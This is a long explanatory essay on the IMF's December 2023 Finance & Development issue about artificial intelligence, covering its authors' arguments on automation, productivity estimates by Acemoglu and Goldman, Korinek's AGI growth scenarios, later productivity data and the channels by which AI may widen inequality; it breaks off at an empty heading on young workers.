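# The December 2023 issue of the IMF's Finance and Development on artificial intelligence

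## What the issue contains and how its authors describe machines and work

*Finance & Development* is the quarterly magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial crises and monitors its member countries' economies. The December 2023 issue, *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 60, number 4), is mostly about AI, but it also covers subjects such as China's economy, the history of inflation and the supply of critical minerals. The publisher states in the masthead that the opinions belong to the authors and "do not necessarily reflect IMF policy". This applies even to the several articles by IMF staff, so quoting any of them as the IMF's position would be a mistake.

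The issue marked the first anniversary of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *The AI Awakening*, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Bhatt (2023), wrote that early excitement had given way to worry about jobs, inequality, misinformation and bias, and called the issue "an early attempt" to work out how AI would affect growth, jobs, inequality and finance. The table lists the AI articles, with the economic essays first.

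| Author | Position in 2023 | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger | Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab | AI could improve or worsen productivity growth, income inequality and the dominance of large firms, and without deliberate policy the worse outcome is the easier one to reach. |
| Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson | Economists at MIT; Johnson is a former IMF chief economist | AI will bring shared prosperity only if it complements workers instead of replacing them. |
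| Anton Korinek | Economist at the University of Virginia | Governments should plan for several futures, including the arrival within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can. |
| Andrew Berg, Chris Papageorgiou and Maryam Vaziri | Economists at the IMF | Earlier technology widened wage gaps, but generative AI may break the pattern, because the least skilled users gained most in early studies. |
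| Gita Gopinath | First deputy managing director of the IMF, its second-ranking official | AI operates across borders, so countries need a common framework for governing it. |
| Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman | President of the consultancy Eurasia Group; chief executive of Inflection AI | AI changes too fast for rigid rules, so governments should start from five shared principles. |
| Hélène Landemore | Political scientist at Yale | AI can help very large numbers of citizens deliberate together, which would also strengthen democratic control of AI. |
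| Nandan Nilekani and Tanuj Bhojwani | Chairman of the software company Infosys; head of People+AI | By 2030 more people will use AI daily in India than in any other country. |
| Daniel Björkegren and Joshua Blumenstock | Economist at Columbia; information scientist at Berkeley | AI helps the poor only after careful local adaptation, as in Togo, where the government used phone and satellite data to direct cash aid. |
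| Jeff Kearns | Staff writer | Banks and central banks are adopting AI quickly, at the risk of making a future financial crisis worse. |
| Robert Horn | Freelance journalist | AI can help fewer farmers grow more food, although few farmers use it yet. |
| Kerry Dooley Young | Freelance journalist | AI can extend medical screening to more people, but tools built on unrepresentative patient data can do harm. |
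| Jeremy Wagstaff | Technology consultant and former journalist | The war in Ukraine has sped up military uses of AI and given private companies a large part in them. |
| Hervé Tourpe | Head of the IMF's Digital Advisory Unit | Generative AI promises a surge of creativity and productivity but needs close oversight. |

The issue also contains a glossary and a profile of Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who studies inequality. Katz considers whether AI will mainly help people who already hold well-paid professional jobs, or make their expertise less scarce and so help workers in the middle.

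Some contributors had a stake in their subject. Suleyman ran an AI company while advising governments on how to regulate such companies, and his essay with Bremmer recommends that regulators collaborate with the industry and that AI firms become parties to international agreements. Brynjolfsson and Unger raise the possibility that early AI developers will encourage strict rules to protect their lead. But Bremmer and Suleyman also write that AI firms have little incentive to regulate themselves, an argument that does not favor the industry. Suleyman has since become chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that he has called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, partly by disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties.

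Nilekani was the founding chairman of the agency behind Aadhaar, the national digital identity system that the India article presents as one of the country's great advantages. The article also praises People+AI, which Bhojwani headed. Landemore disclosed that she was on the board of academic advisers to an OpenAI grant programme that her essay describes with approval. Acemoglu and Johnson adapted their essay from their book, *Power and Progress*. They later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, according to MIT Sloan.

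### Average and marginal productivity

The economic essays all treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Their authors ask which tasks machines will do, which people will do, and how demand for workers changes as that division shifts. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) give the fullest account in *Rebalancing AI*.

Acemoglu and Johnson criticize what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that technological change, including automation, raises productivity, that higher productivity raises wages, and that prosperity therefore spreads. They argue that this does not happen automatically, and they see the belief behind the optimistic growth forecasts circulating in 2023. MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?* uses the term for the outcome itself, in which workers do share the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson come close to that sense when they discuss what does and does not set the bandwagon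 in motion.

They think the weak link is the step from productivity to wages, because "productivity" can mean two things. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers or hours worked, and it is what most people mean when they say a country or a firm has become more productive. Marginal productivity is the output that one more worker would add, and it is what matters to a firm deciding whether to hire and how much to pay.

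A hypothetical workshop shows how average productivity can rise while the output an extra worker would add stays the same. Ten workers make 100 units a day by hand, 10 each, and an eleventh would add another 10. The owner then installs a machine that makes 40 units a day by itself and keeps six workers, who still make 10 each. Output is still 100, but average productivity has risen by two-thirds, from 10 units per worker to 16.7. A seventh worker would still add only 10 units, so the owner has no reason to pay more for one. If each worker earns the value of what he or she adds, the wage bill has fallen from the value of 100 units to the value of 60. And if the owner can get 10 extra units by running the machine longer, for less than a day's wage, even the old wage is too much to offer a seventh worker.

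Economists have often assumed that the two measures move together, and in a later paper Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, explain when the assumption holds. One case is an economy that fits the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard textbook formula:

$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as machines, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the general state of technology. Average productivity is $Y/L$. Marginal productivity, the derivative of $Y$ with respect to $L$, is $(1-\alpha)Y/L$. If $\alpha$ is constant, marginal productivity is a fixed fraction of average productivity, so the two change by the same percentage.

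With automation, average productivity can rise while workers' marginal productivity falls. A simple way to represent machines taking over tasks is to raise $\alpha$. If it rises from one-third to one-half, again using invented numbers, labour's share drops from two-thirds to one-half, and output per worker has to grow by a third to restore marginal productivity to its original level. Any smaller increase would leave workers worth less to their employers than before.

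The two measures also move together if doubling all inputs doubles output and machines don't become more expensive as firms buy more of them. Capital then earns the same return as before, so all of the gain goes to labour. Acemoglu and Johnson say that outside such special cases, theory does not guarantee that the measures move together. Wages can therefore lag behind output per worker, but the theory does not establish how often they do.

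They find examples of both outcomes within a few decades of British cotton history. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work; by about 1795, with powered machines, it took 300. Many spinners lost their work. But the cheap yarn created more work for weavers, who still wove by hand at home, and the trade absorbed thousands of people, including former spinners. Then factory owners adopted power looms, and this time no neighbouring trade took in the displaced workers. The real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

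In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told his fellow members of Parliament that machines did not reduce the demand for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing the claim. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed his mind, though they admit that nobody has found the moment when it happened. They also partly blame politics, since British workers at the time could neither vote nor legally bargain together. They therefore explain wages by both marginal productivity and the power to claim a share.

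### Automation, augmentation and new tasks

In the issue, automation means a machine or program takes over a task that a person did. Augmentation means a tool makes a person better at a task or able to do a new one; Acemoglu and Johnson call such technology "human-complementary". New tasks are kinds of work that did not exist before the technology.

*Automation and New Tasks*, a 2019 paper by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, sets out the formal version. In their framework, automation has a displacement effect, which always lowers the labour share, the part of an industry's value added that is paid to workers. New tasks have the opposite effect, called a "reinstatement effect", and always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri use the same framework in their essay when they describe a race between automating routine tasks and creating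 new ones.

Acemoglu and Johnson's clearest example of bad automation is the self-checkout till. A supermarket that installs one needs fewer cashiers because customers do the scanning unpaid. Groceries do not get much cheaper, farms do not produce more food, and nobody's life changes much. They call this so-so automation because it displaces workers but saves too little to create jobs elsewhere. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) shows Acemoglu and Restrepo already using the term, and Brynjolfsson and Unger borrow the idea and the example for their pessimistic forecast of AI and growth.

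Workers therefore have more to fear from mediocre machines than from excellent ones. A machine that cuts costs drastically displaces people, but it also makes the product cheaper, so sales grow and the firm may hire for the tasks it has not automated. Customers also have money left over to spend on other things. A mediocre machine displaces the same people but cuts costs much less, so it brings few of these benefits.

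Software that helps a car mechanic work more precisely is a case of augmentation. It replaces no one, and it makes the next mechanic a garage hires more useful too. In the invented workshop, the equivalent would be a better hand tool that let each worker make 12 units instead of 10, raising both average and marginal productivity to 12.

Henry Ford's factories were heavily automated and still created jobs. From the 1910s, Ford's methods replaced much manual work, but they also required people to design parts, run and maintain machines, solve technical problems and keep records, in numbers that earlier carmakers had never needed. Productivity rose greatly. Mass production of cars helped the oil, steel and chemical industries grow, and cheap transport made new kinds of shops, entertainment and services possible. Strong unions helped workers get a share of the gains, according to *Power and Progress*,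 markusacademy's notes on the book's argument.

Acemoglu and Johnson give new tasks the most weight of these mechanisms. They point to network engineers, data analysts and MRI radiologists, occupations unknown 80 years earlier, and argue that since about 1970 automation has outpaced the creation of such work. Without it, large productivity gains may not be enough. In the American Midwest, they write, industrial robots raised output but also contributed to mass layoffs and long regional decline.

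The distinction between automation and augmentation is less clear than it appears in the 2023 essay, and two of its authors have since revised it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) sort technologies into five kinds and judge only one, the kind that creates new tasks, to be unambiguously good for workers. A tool that only speeds up existing work no longer meets that standard. An electrician with a powered cable stripper finishes sooner, but if the price of installing cable falls faster than output rises, the electrician's pay goes down. Tools that let less expert people do experts' work are also not clearly good for workers, since they help the newcomers but expose the experts to competition.

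Their hypothetical example resembles the car mechanic's case. One AI tool guides untrained people through aircraft repairs, and airlines stop paying for skill. Another advises trained technicians on difficult faults, which makes them more valuable but also lets novices compete with veterans. A third teaches technicians to maintain spacecraft, which almost nobody does yet, so nobody loses out. All three tools are software for mechanics, so whether the program in the 2023 essay augments its user or devalues the trade depends on details of its design and use that the essay does not give.

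In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the newer scheme fails as well. He objects that teaching people to read also destroyed the premium that the literate few once enjoyed, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call such technologies ambiguous rather than harmful, which weakens this objection. Gans's stronger objection is that a technology's effects are difficult to predict, so nobody can reliably say in advance which category it belongs to. Acemoglu and colleagues' own example, an AI aid for teachers, might lead schools to hire more teachers, or might let less qualified people do the job. The categories work better for explaining what the assembly line did than for sorting products that are still in development.

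Korinek's essay in Finance & Development argues that new tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. Korinek sets out two views of the human brain. In one, the complexity of the work people can master has no limit, and as machines take the simpler tasks, workers move up to harder ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. In the other, human ability has a ceiling, and machines that reach it can do both the old tasks and the new ones. Acemoglu and Johnson mention AGI as an ambition that draws researchers towards automation, but they do not examine what would happen if the researchers succeeded. In Korinek's account of that outcome, the jobs left to people are the ones society chooses to reserve for them, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. He calls these "nostalgic" jobs.

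## How much AI could raise output

In 2023 the best evidence that AI raises productivity came from experiments on single tasks. *Harnessing AI for Global Good* (Gopinath 2023) describes an experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did writing assignments, half of them with access to ChatGPT. Access cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the quality of the work by 18 percent.

Someone who needs 40 percent less time for each writing assignment with an AI tool can finish two-thirds more assignments in an hour. But writing is only part of most jobs. If a manager spends a tenth of the week writing, the same tool frees 4 percent of the week, and the employer gains only if the manager puts that time to use.

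Gopinath also cites studies of firms, which suggest that AI could add 2 to 3 percentage points a year to productivity growth on average, and in some cases nearly 7. She warns that the effect on the whole economy is hard to gauge from such studies, but does not explain why. One reason is that a firm can use AI to take customers from its rivals, which adds nothing to national output. Another is that when AI replaces workers, the effect on national output depends on what those workers produce next.

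### A higher level of output or faster growth

Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe two possible futures for productivity. US productivity has grown slowly for most of the past 50 years, except around 2000, and in one future AI does little to change that. Adoption stays slow and mostly confined to large firms, managers fail to reorganize work around AI, and firms buy a lot of so-so automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. Displaced workers end up in less productive jobs. Disputes over copyright in training data and strict regulation slow development further. Even real gains might take decades to show up in the statistics, as they did with computers.

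Brynjolfsson and Unger also describe another path, on which AI helps with a large share of most workers' tasks and frees them for inventive work. It captures know-how that experienced people have but cannot easily explain. Robots extend the gains to physical work, and AI speeds up science, including research on AI itself. They expect this economy to have a "permanently higher growth rate" as well as a higher level of productivity.

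Ten years of data would not be enough to distinguish a one-time rise in output from a permanent rise in its growth rate, though the difference is large in the long run. Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent over ten years and then has no further effect. Growth is about one percentage point faster for a decade and then returns to its old rate. If growth instead rises permanently from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, output is also about 10 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 63 percent higher after fifty.

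Permanently faster growth is also much harder to justify. Brynjolfsson and Unger imagine a workforce that increasingly resembles a society of researchers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a growth theory in which a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because new ideas become harder to find. Research effort would have to keep growing, but the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. The case for permanently faster growth therefore depends mainly on AI that keeps improving itself, which Brynjolfsson and Unger mention only briefly.

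### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu and Johnson doubt even the forecasts of a temporary boost. They single out Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years and raise global output by 7 percent. They also mention industry insiders who see a 10 percent chance of "explosive growth", with world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. They expect that AI could raise world output over five years, but by less than enthusiasts claim, and that it might modestly raise growth after that. They concede that the gains could become sizable as costs fall and reliability improves.

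Most of their essay is about whether workers share in the gains, which is a separate question from how large the gains are. They give no estimate to compare with Goldman's. Acemoglu (2024) later gave one in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. He starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that the economy-wide gain roughly equals the share of the economy's tasks that become cheaper, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

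He estimates that 20 percent of US labour tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, meaning that they overlap with what AI can do. From a study of computer vision he takes the share of exposed tasks in which AI would be worth its cost, 23 percent. For the saving, he averages the writing experiment with a study of a call centre and gets 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for only a little over half of total costs, so this comes to 14.4 percent overall. The result is

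$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$

or at most 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years.

Goldman's 1.5 points can't be compared directly with this number because they are added to growth every year, while Acemoglu's figure is the total for a decade, or about 0.064 points a year. Goldman also forecasts average productivity, which rises when firms buy more equipment, whereas TFP excludes that equipment's contribution. When Acemoglu allows for investment, he estimates that GDP would rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or up to 1.56 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation. Goldman's comparable figure is 15 percent, according to Investing.com's *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*.

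The estimates still differ by a factor of more than ten. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually automate 25 percent of work tasks, while Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6 percent within ten years. This difference accounts for a factor of about five. Goldman's economists attribute the rest to different assumptions about workers moving to other jobs.

More capable AI would raise all three of Acemoglu's inputs. It could do more tasks, be worth paying for in more of them, and save more on each. Cheaper computing would also raise the share of tasks in which AI is worth paying for. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, doubling each would raise the estimate eightfold, to about 5.3 percent, although the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

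Korinek and colleagues estimate from usage of Anthropic's model Claude that AI has reached 14 percent of work tasks, and from business surveys that people use it about one in ten times those tasks come up. Together, these figures imply that AI affected about 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. In their most cautious scenario, the share reaches 4 percent by 2030, close to Acemoglu's figure for a full decade.

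Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high. Experiments have tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expects AI to do worse where the right decision depends on context. He assumes that 27 percent of exposed tasks are harder in this way and that AI raises productivity on them by a quarter as much as on the easy ones, which lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative. He also warns that some of the output AI adds could be harmful, such as manipulative advertising, and gives an illustration in which GDP rises by 2 percent while people end up worse off.

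Acemoglu's most consequential choice is to leave out AI's effect on science. In 2024 he did not expect AI to produce large scientific advances within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this removes the most important channel, since even a moderate increase in the use of computing in research could double productivity growth. The 2026 scenarios partly support Acemoglu. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds well under 1 percent to average productivity by 2030, even if AI advances very fast, because physical work still slows research. But they leave out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, and they regard their result as a likely lower bound.

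### Korinek's scenarios

Acemoglu estimates how many tasks AI will take over in ten years. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023) considers what happens if AI eventually takes over all tasks, which is possible only if human ability has an upper limit.

Korinek's business-as-usual scenario assumes no ceiling on the complexity of tasks people can do, and displaced workers move to jobs that are on average more productive. The other two scenarios assume there is a ceiling, which AI reaches after 20 years in the baseline scenario and after five in the aggressive one. These timelines come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested in May 2023 that artificial general intelligence might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek gave each of the three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent.

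The results come from a model that Korinek and Suh (2024) set out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into very small tasks that never change, and rank them by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises exponentially as computing improves. A new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines old tasks, so new occupations do not by themselves protect workers, as Acemoglu and Johnson hope they will. As long as labour is scarce, output is

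$Y = A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{K}{\Phi}\right)^{r} + (1-\Phi)\left(\frac{L}{1-\Phi}\right)^{r}\right]^{1/r}$

As in the Cobb-Douglas formula, $K$ is capital, $L$ labour and $A$ technology. The share of tasks that machines can do is $\Phi$, so each of those tasks gets $K/\Phi$ units of capital and each remaining task gets $L/(1-\Phi)$ units of labour. The exponent $r$ is $1-1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set $\sigma$ below 1, so the tasks depend on each other, as in a restaurant where more waiters cannot make up for a missing cook.

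An invented economy with four units of capital, one unit of labour, $A = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ shows what follows.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first. Machines are plentiful, so the tasks that only people can do limit output, and an extra worker is very valuable. As those tasks become fewer, the same number of people crowd into them and each adds less. Once 80 percent of tasks are automated, labour is no longer scarcer than capital. From then on firms use people and machines interchangeably, output is $A(K+L)$, and a worker earns what a unit of capital earns. At that point output is five times its original level, but the wage has fallen back to its original level.

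This example holds the amount of capital fixed. If firms keep adding machines, labour becomes scarce again and wages can keep rising, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. Workers are certain to lose that race once machines can do everything, because an extra person then adds no more to output than an extra machine, however many machines there are. Output also no longer depends on the number of workers, so the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines.

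In the simulations, output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual and eventually by 18 percent a year with AGI. Wages collapse after about three years in the aggressive scenario, while in the baseline scenario they rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. The simulation's starting values imply that wages fall nearly two-thirds from their initial level. In a fourth case, which the magazine essay omits, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse in that case too, but begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

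The direction of these results is more certain than their size. With full automation, the long-run growth rate is $(A-\rho-\delta)/\eta$, where $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out and $\rho$ and $\eta$ describe how willing people are to wait for consumption. Korinek and Suh's values give $(0.5-0.04-0.1)/2$, or 18 percent. With an $A$ of 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent. If a resource such as minerals is in fixed supply, growth eventually stops and wages fall even without AGI. Korinek presents the scenarios as illustrations and says that regulation, chip shortages and slow-moving organizations, among other things, could delay them.

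### The 2026 scenarios and forecasts of AGI

Korinek, the growth economist Charles Jones and three co-authors published new scenarios in September 2026 through a research institute at the AI company Anthropic. The scenarios run only to 2030. They cover the automation of cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and assume no rapid progress in robotics. Korinek and his co-authors do not assign them probabilities.

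| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks affected by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
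| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate close to the modest scenario and Goldman's close to the substantial one. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI, and the median respondent's answers imply a result near the substantial scenario.

The average wage rises even in the extreme scenario because machines still cannot do the work of electricians or builders, whose labour becomes scarcer as cognitive work gets cheaper. But if capital responds less readily to higher returns than the authors assume, the average wage in that scenario ends 9.2 percent below the path without AI instead of 9.7 percent above it.

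Even the extreme scenario is slower than the aggressive one of 2023, in which machines could do all human work by the end of 2028. Forecasts of AGI, however, have moved earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. In the same month, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

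If these forecasts are right, AI will have the abilities that Korinek's five-year scenario requires slightly earlier than the scenario assumes. The economic results would take longer, because firms would still have to use the systems in most kinds of work and build enough computing capacity to run them, and robots would have to do the physical tasks.

### What the productivity data show

Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have already begun. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, as The Decoder reports. He based his argument on new employment figures, in which the US government cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Fortune. Output kept growing, which implies higher average productivity.

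The revision explains little, however, because it removed only about 400,000 of nearly 160 million jobs, or a quarter of 1 percent. The Decoder adds that spending on AI infrastructure may explain some of the growth in output, since building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in the statistics on employment, productivity or inflation.

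Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. He finds that average productivity in the US has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s and nearly 3 percent in the boom of 1995 to 2004. The faster growth began before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it alone. Syverson points to the wave of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic as another possible cause.

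Syverson also finds that the industries that adopted AI most widely tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the pattern is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It becomes more than twice as strong when he leaves out retail, where productivity rose sharply with little use of AI, though he admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is poor statistics.

The latest official figure is no stronger. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Adding Goldman's 1.5 points to productivity growth in the 2010s would give about 3 percent, which the economy has not reached. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about a tenth of a point of GDP growth a year,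 far too little to detect in figures that vary this much.

Supporters of the optimistic view explain weak productivity figures with the productivity J-curve, an idea Syverson developed with Brynjolfsson and the economist Daniel Rock. Firms that adopt a major new technology first spend heavily on training and reorganization. Official accounts record the cost but not the lasting asset it creates, so they understate productivity at first and overstate it later. The three economists found that the early phase can last more than a decade. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the optimistic view hard to test, because it fits both weak figures now and strong ones later.

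Korinek would not expect the statistics to show a boom yet either. His slides for a Bank of England talk, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), list money, chips and talent flowing into AI as early symptoms of a take-off, and rapid economic growth as a late one. The scenarios he co-authored barely differ from each other before the end of 2027.

In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. A month earlier, he had told MIT Technology Review that his view had changed little in two years, and noted that studies had yet to show a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs, according to Digital Today. The lack of a clear effect is better evidence against mass job losses than against large gains in output,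 which could happen without mass job losses.

Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and that he doubts it is near because current models still do badly at too much real work. In Korinek's model, the take-off depends on the same condition. The two economists differ mainly on how soon AI could meet it. If the forecasts of November 2026 are right, Acemoglu's ten-year estimate will be out of date well before the ten years are up.

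## How the gains are divided among workers, firms and countries

If AI does raise output, the extra income could still go mostly to a few people, companies or countries. Over the past 40 years, Brynjolfsson and Unger write, computers took over routine office jobs in the middle of the pay scale, while the chief executive and the janitor stayed. In the worse of the two futures they describe for workers, AI also takes over better-paid work, including work that people used to consider creative. They don't expect mass unemployment. Displaced people become nannies, doormen and hospital orderlies, because customers value a human presence in those jobs and the pay is too low to justify buying a machine.

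In the better future, AI mainly helps the least experienced workers improve, and incomes become more equal.

### Gains for novices in a call centre

The main evidence for the better future comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, read each conversation and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats.

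The company could not train everyone at once, because only two people ran the training sessions. Agents on the same team therefore got the assistant in different months, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. This allowed the economists to compare agents who had it with colleagues who were still waiting, using the equation

$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$

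Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems that agent $i$ solved per hour in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ covers whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and $\alpha_i$ is the agent's usual performance. $X_{it}$ is time in the job, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the assistant's effect. It was 0.30 problems an hour, or 15 percent of the earlier average of 1.97. A simpler comparison that ignores differences between agents gives 24 percent, partly because the agents who got the assistant were already solving more problems than the rest.

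The version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 also gives an average gain of 15 percent, but gains varied widely by skill. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 percent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Some of the improvement came from learning. When the system crashed, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although crashes were rare and the estimate is imprecise.

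*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a more recent field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Agents with an AI assistant also responded faster, even later in a chat, when the assistant was no longer operating.

Brynjolfsson and Unger say that incomes would become more equal if employers shared such gains with workers. The call-centre data do not include wages, so it is unclear whether this employer did. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's pay. An agent who solves more problems might therefore earn more, at least until the company raises the targets. The best agents, whose chats were used to train the assistant, lost part of their lead over other agents.

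The company could also use the gain to employ fewer people. If each agent solves 15 percent more problems an hour, the same number of problems takes 13 percent fewer hours.

### Four channels from technology to inequality

Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI's main effect to be more inequality within industrial countries if its development stays on its present course. They base this on American employment since about 1870. Over the following century, they write, machines pushed more than half of the labour force out of farming, but factories and new service industries created skilled jobs that paid better and were less dangerous. After about 1970, new tasks appeared more slowly. This hit people without a four-year degree hardest, and more of them ended up in cleaning, food service and other low-paid work.

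One tool at one company is weak evidence against a fifty-year trend. But the trend may not hold for AI, because earlier software followed explicit rules and so mostly took over routine work, while the call-centre assistant passed on know-how that nobody had written down as rules.

In the same issue, Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri distinguish four channels through which technology can increase inequality. One is skill-biased technology, which raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of unskilled ones. They cite a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy, who explained American wage gaps as a race between the supply of skilled workers and the demand for them. In its standard form the model is

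$\ln\frac{w_S}{w_U} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(D - \ln\frac{S}{U}\right)$

The left side is the wage of skilled workers relative to that of unskilled workers. $S$ and $U$ are the numbers of each, $D$ is the relative demand for skill, and $\sigma$ measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other. In the early 1970s many more people went to college, so $S/U$ rose and the wage gap narrowed. Later, demand for skill grew faster than supply and the gap widened. A technology that helps novices most would lower $D$.

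Cheaper capital can increase inequality even if firms only buy more of the kinds of machines they already use. For example, factories that install machine tools need more programmers and fewer other workers. Berg and his co-authors think information technology has become better at replacing unskilled workers over the past 30 years. They write that society as a whole may gain in the long run, but that real wages could fall for many people, most of them already less well off, during a transition that might last decades.

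Machines can also replace workers entirely in particular tasks. Berg and his co-authors cite work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that this replacement explains most of the change in relative wages between groups of American workers, and that skill-biased technology and foreign trade explain little. Unskilled workers' wages can fall outright when machines take over their tasks, whereas in the standard skill-bias model their wages can still rise even as they fall behind skilled workers.

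The last channel is market power, which affects how the gains are divided between workers and owners. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft own the leading AI systems and rent them to firms in other industries, and so receive a growing share of those industries' income. Large companies can also buy potential rivals and shut them down, or influence regulation in their own favour.

Berg, Papageorgiou and Vaziri drew some hope from early experiments, but those experiments mainly concern skilled workers' advantage over less skilled ones. AI that helps novices can still replace workers in other tasks, and a few companies can still collect much of the profit.

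### Young workers and the labour share

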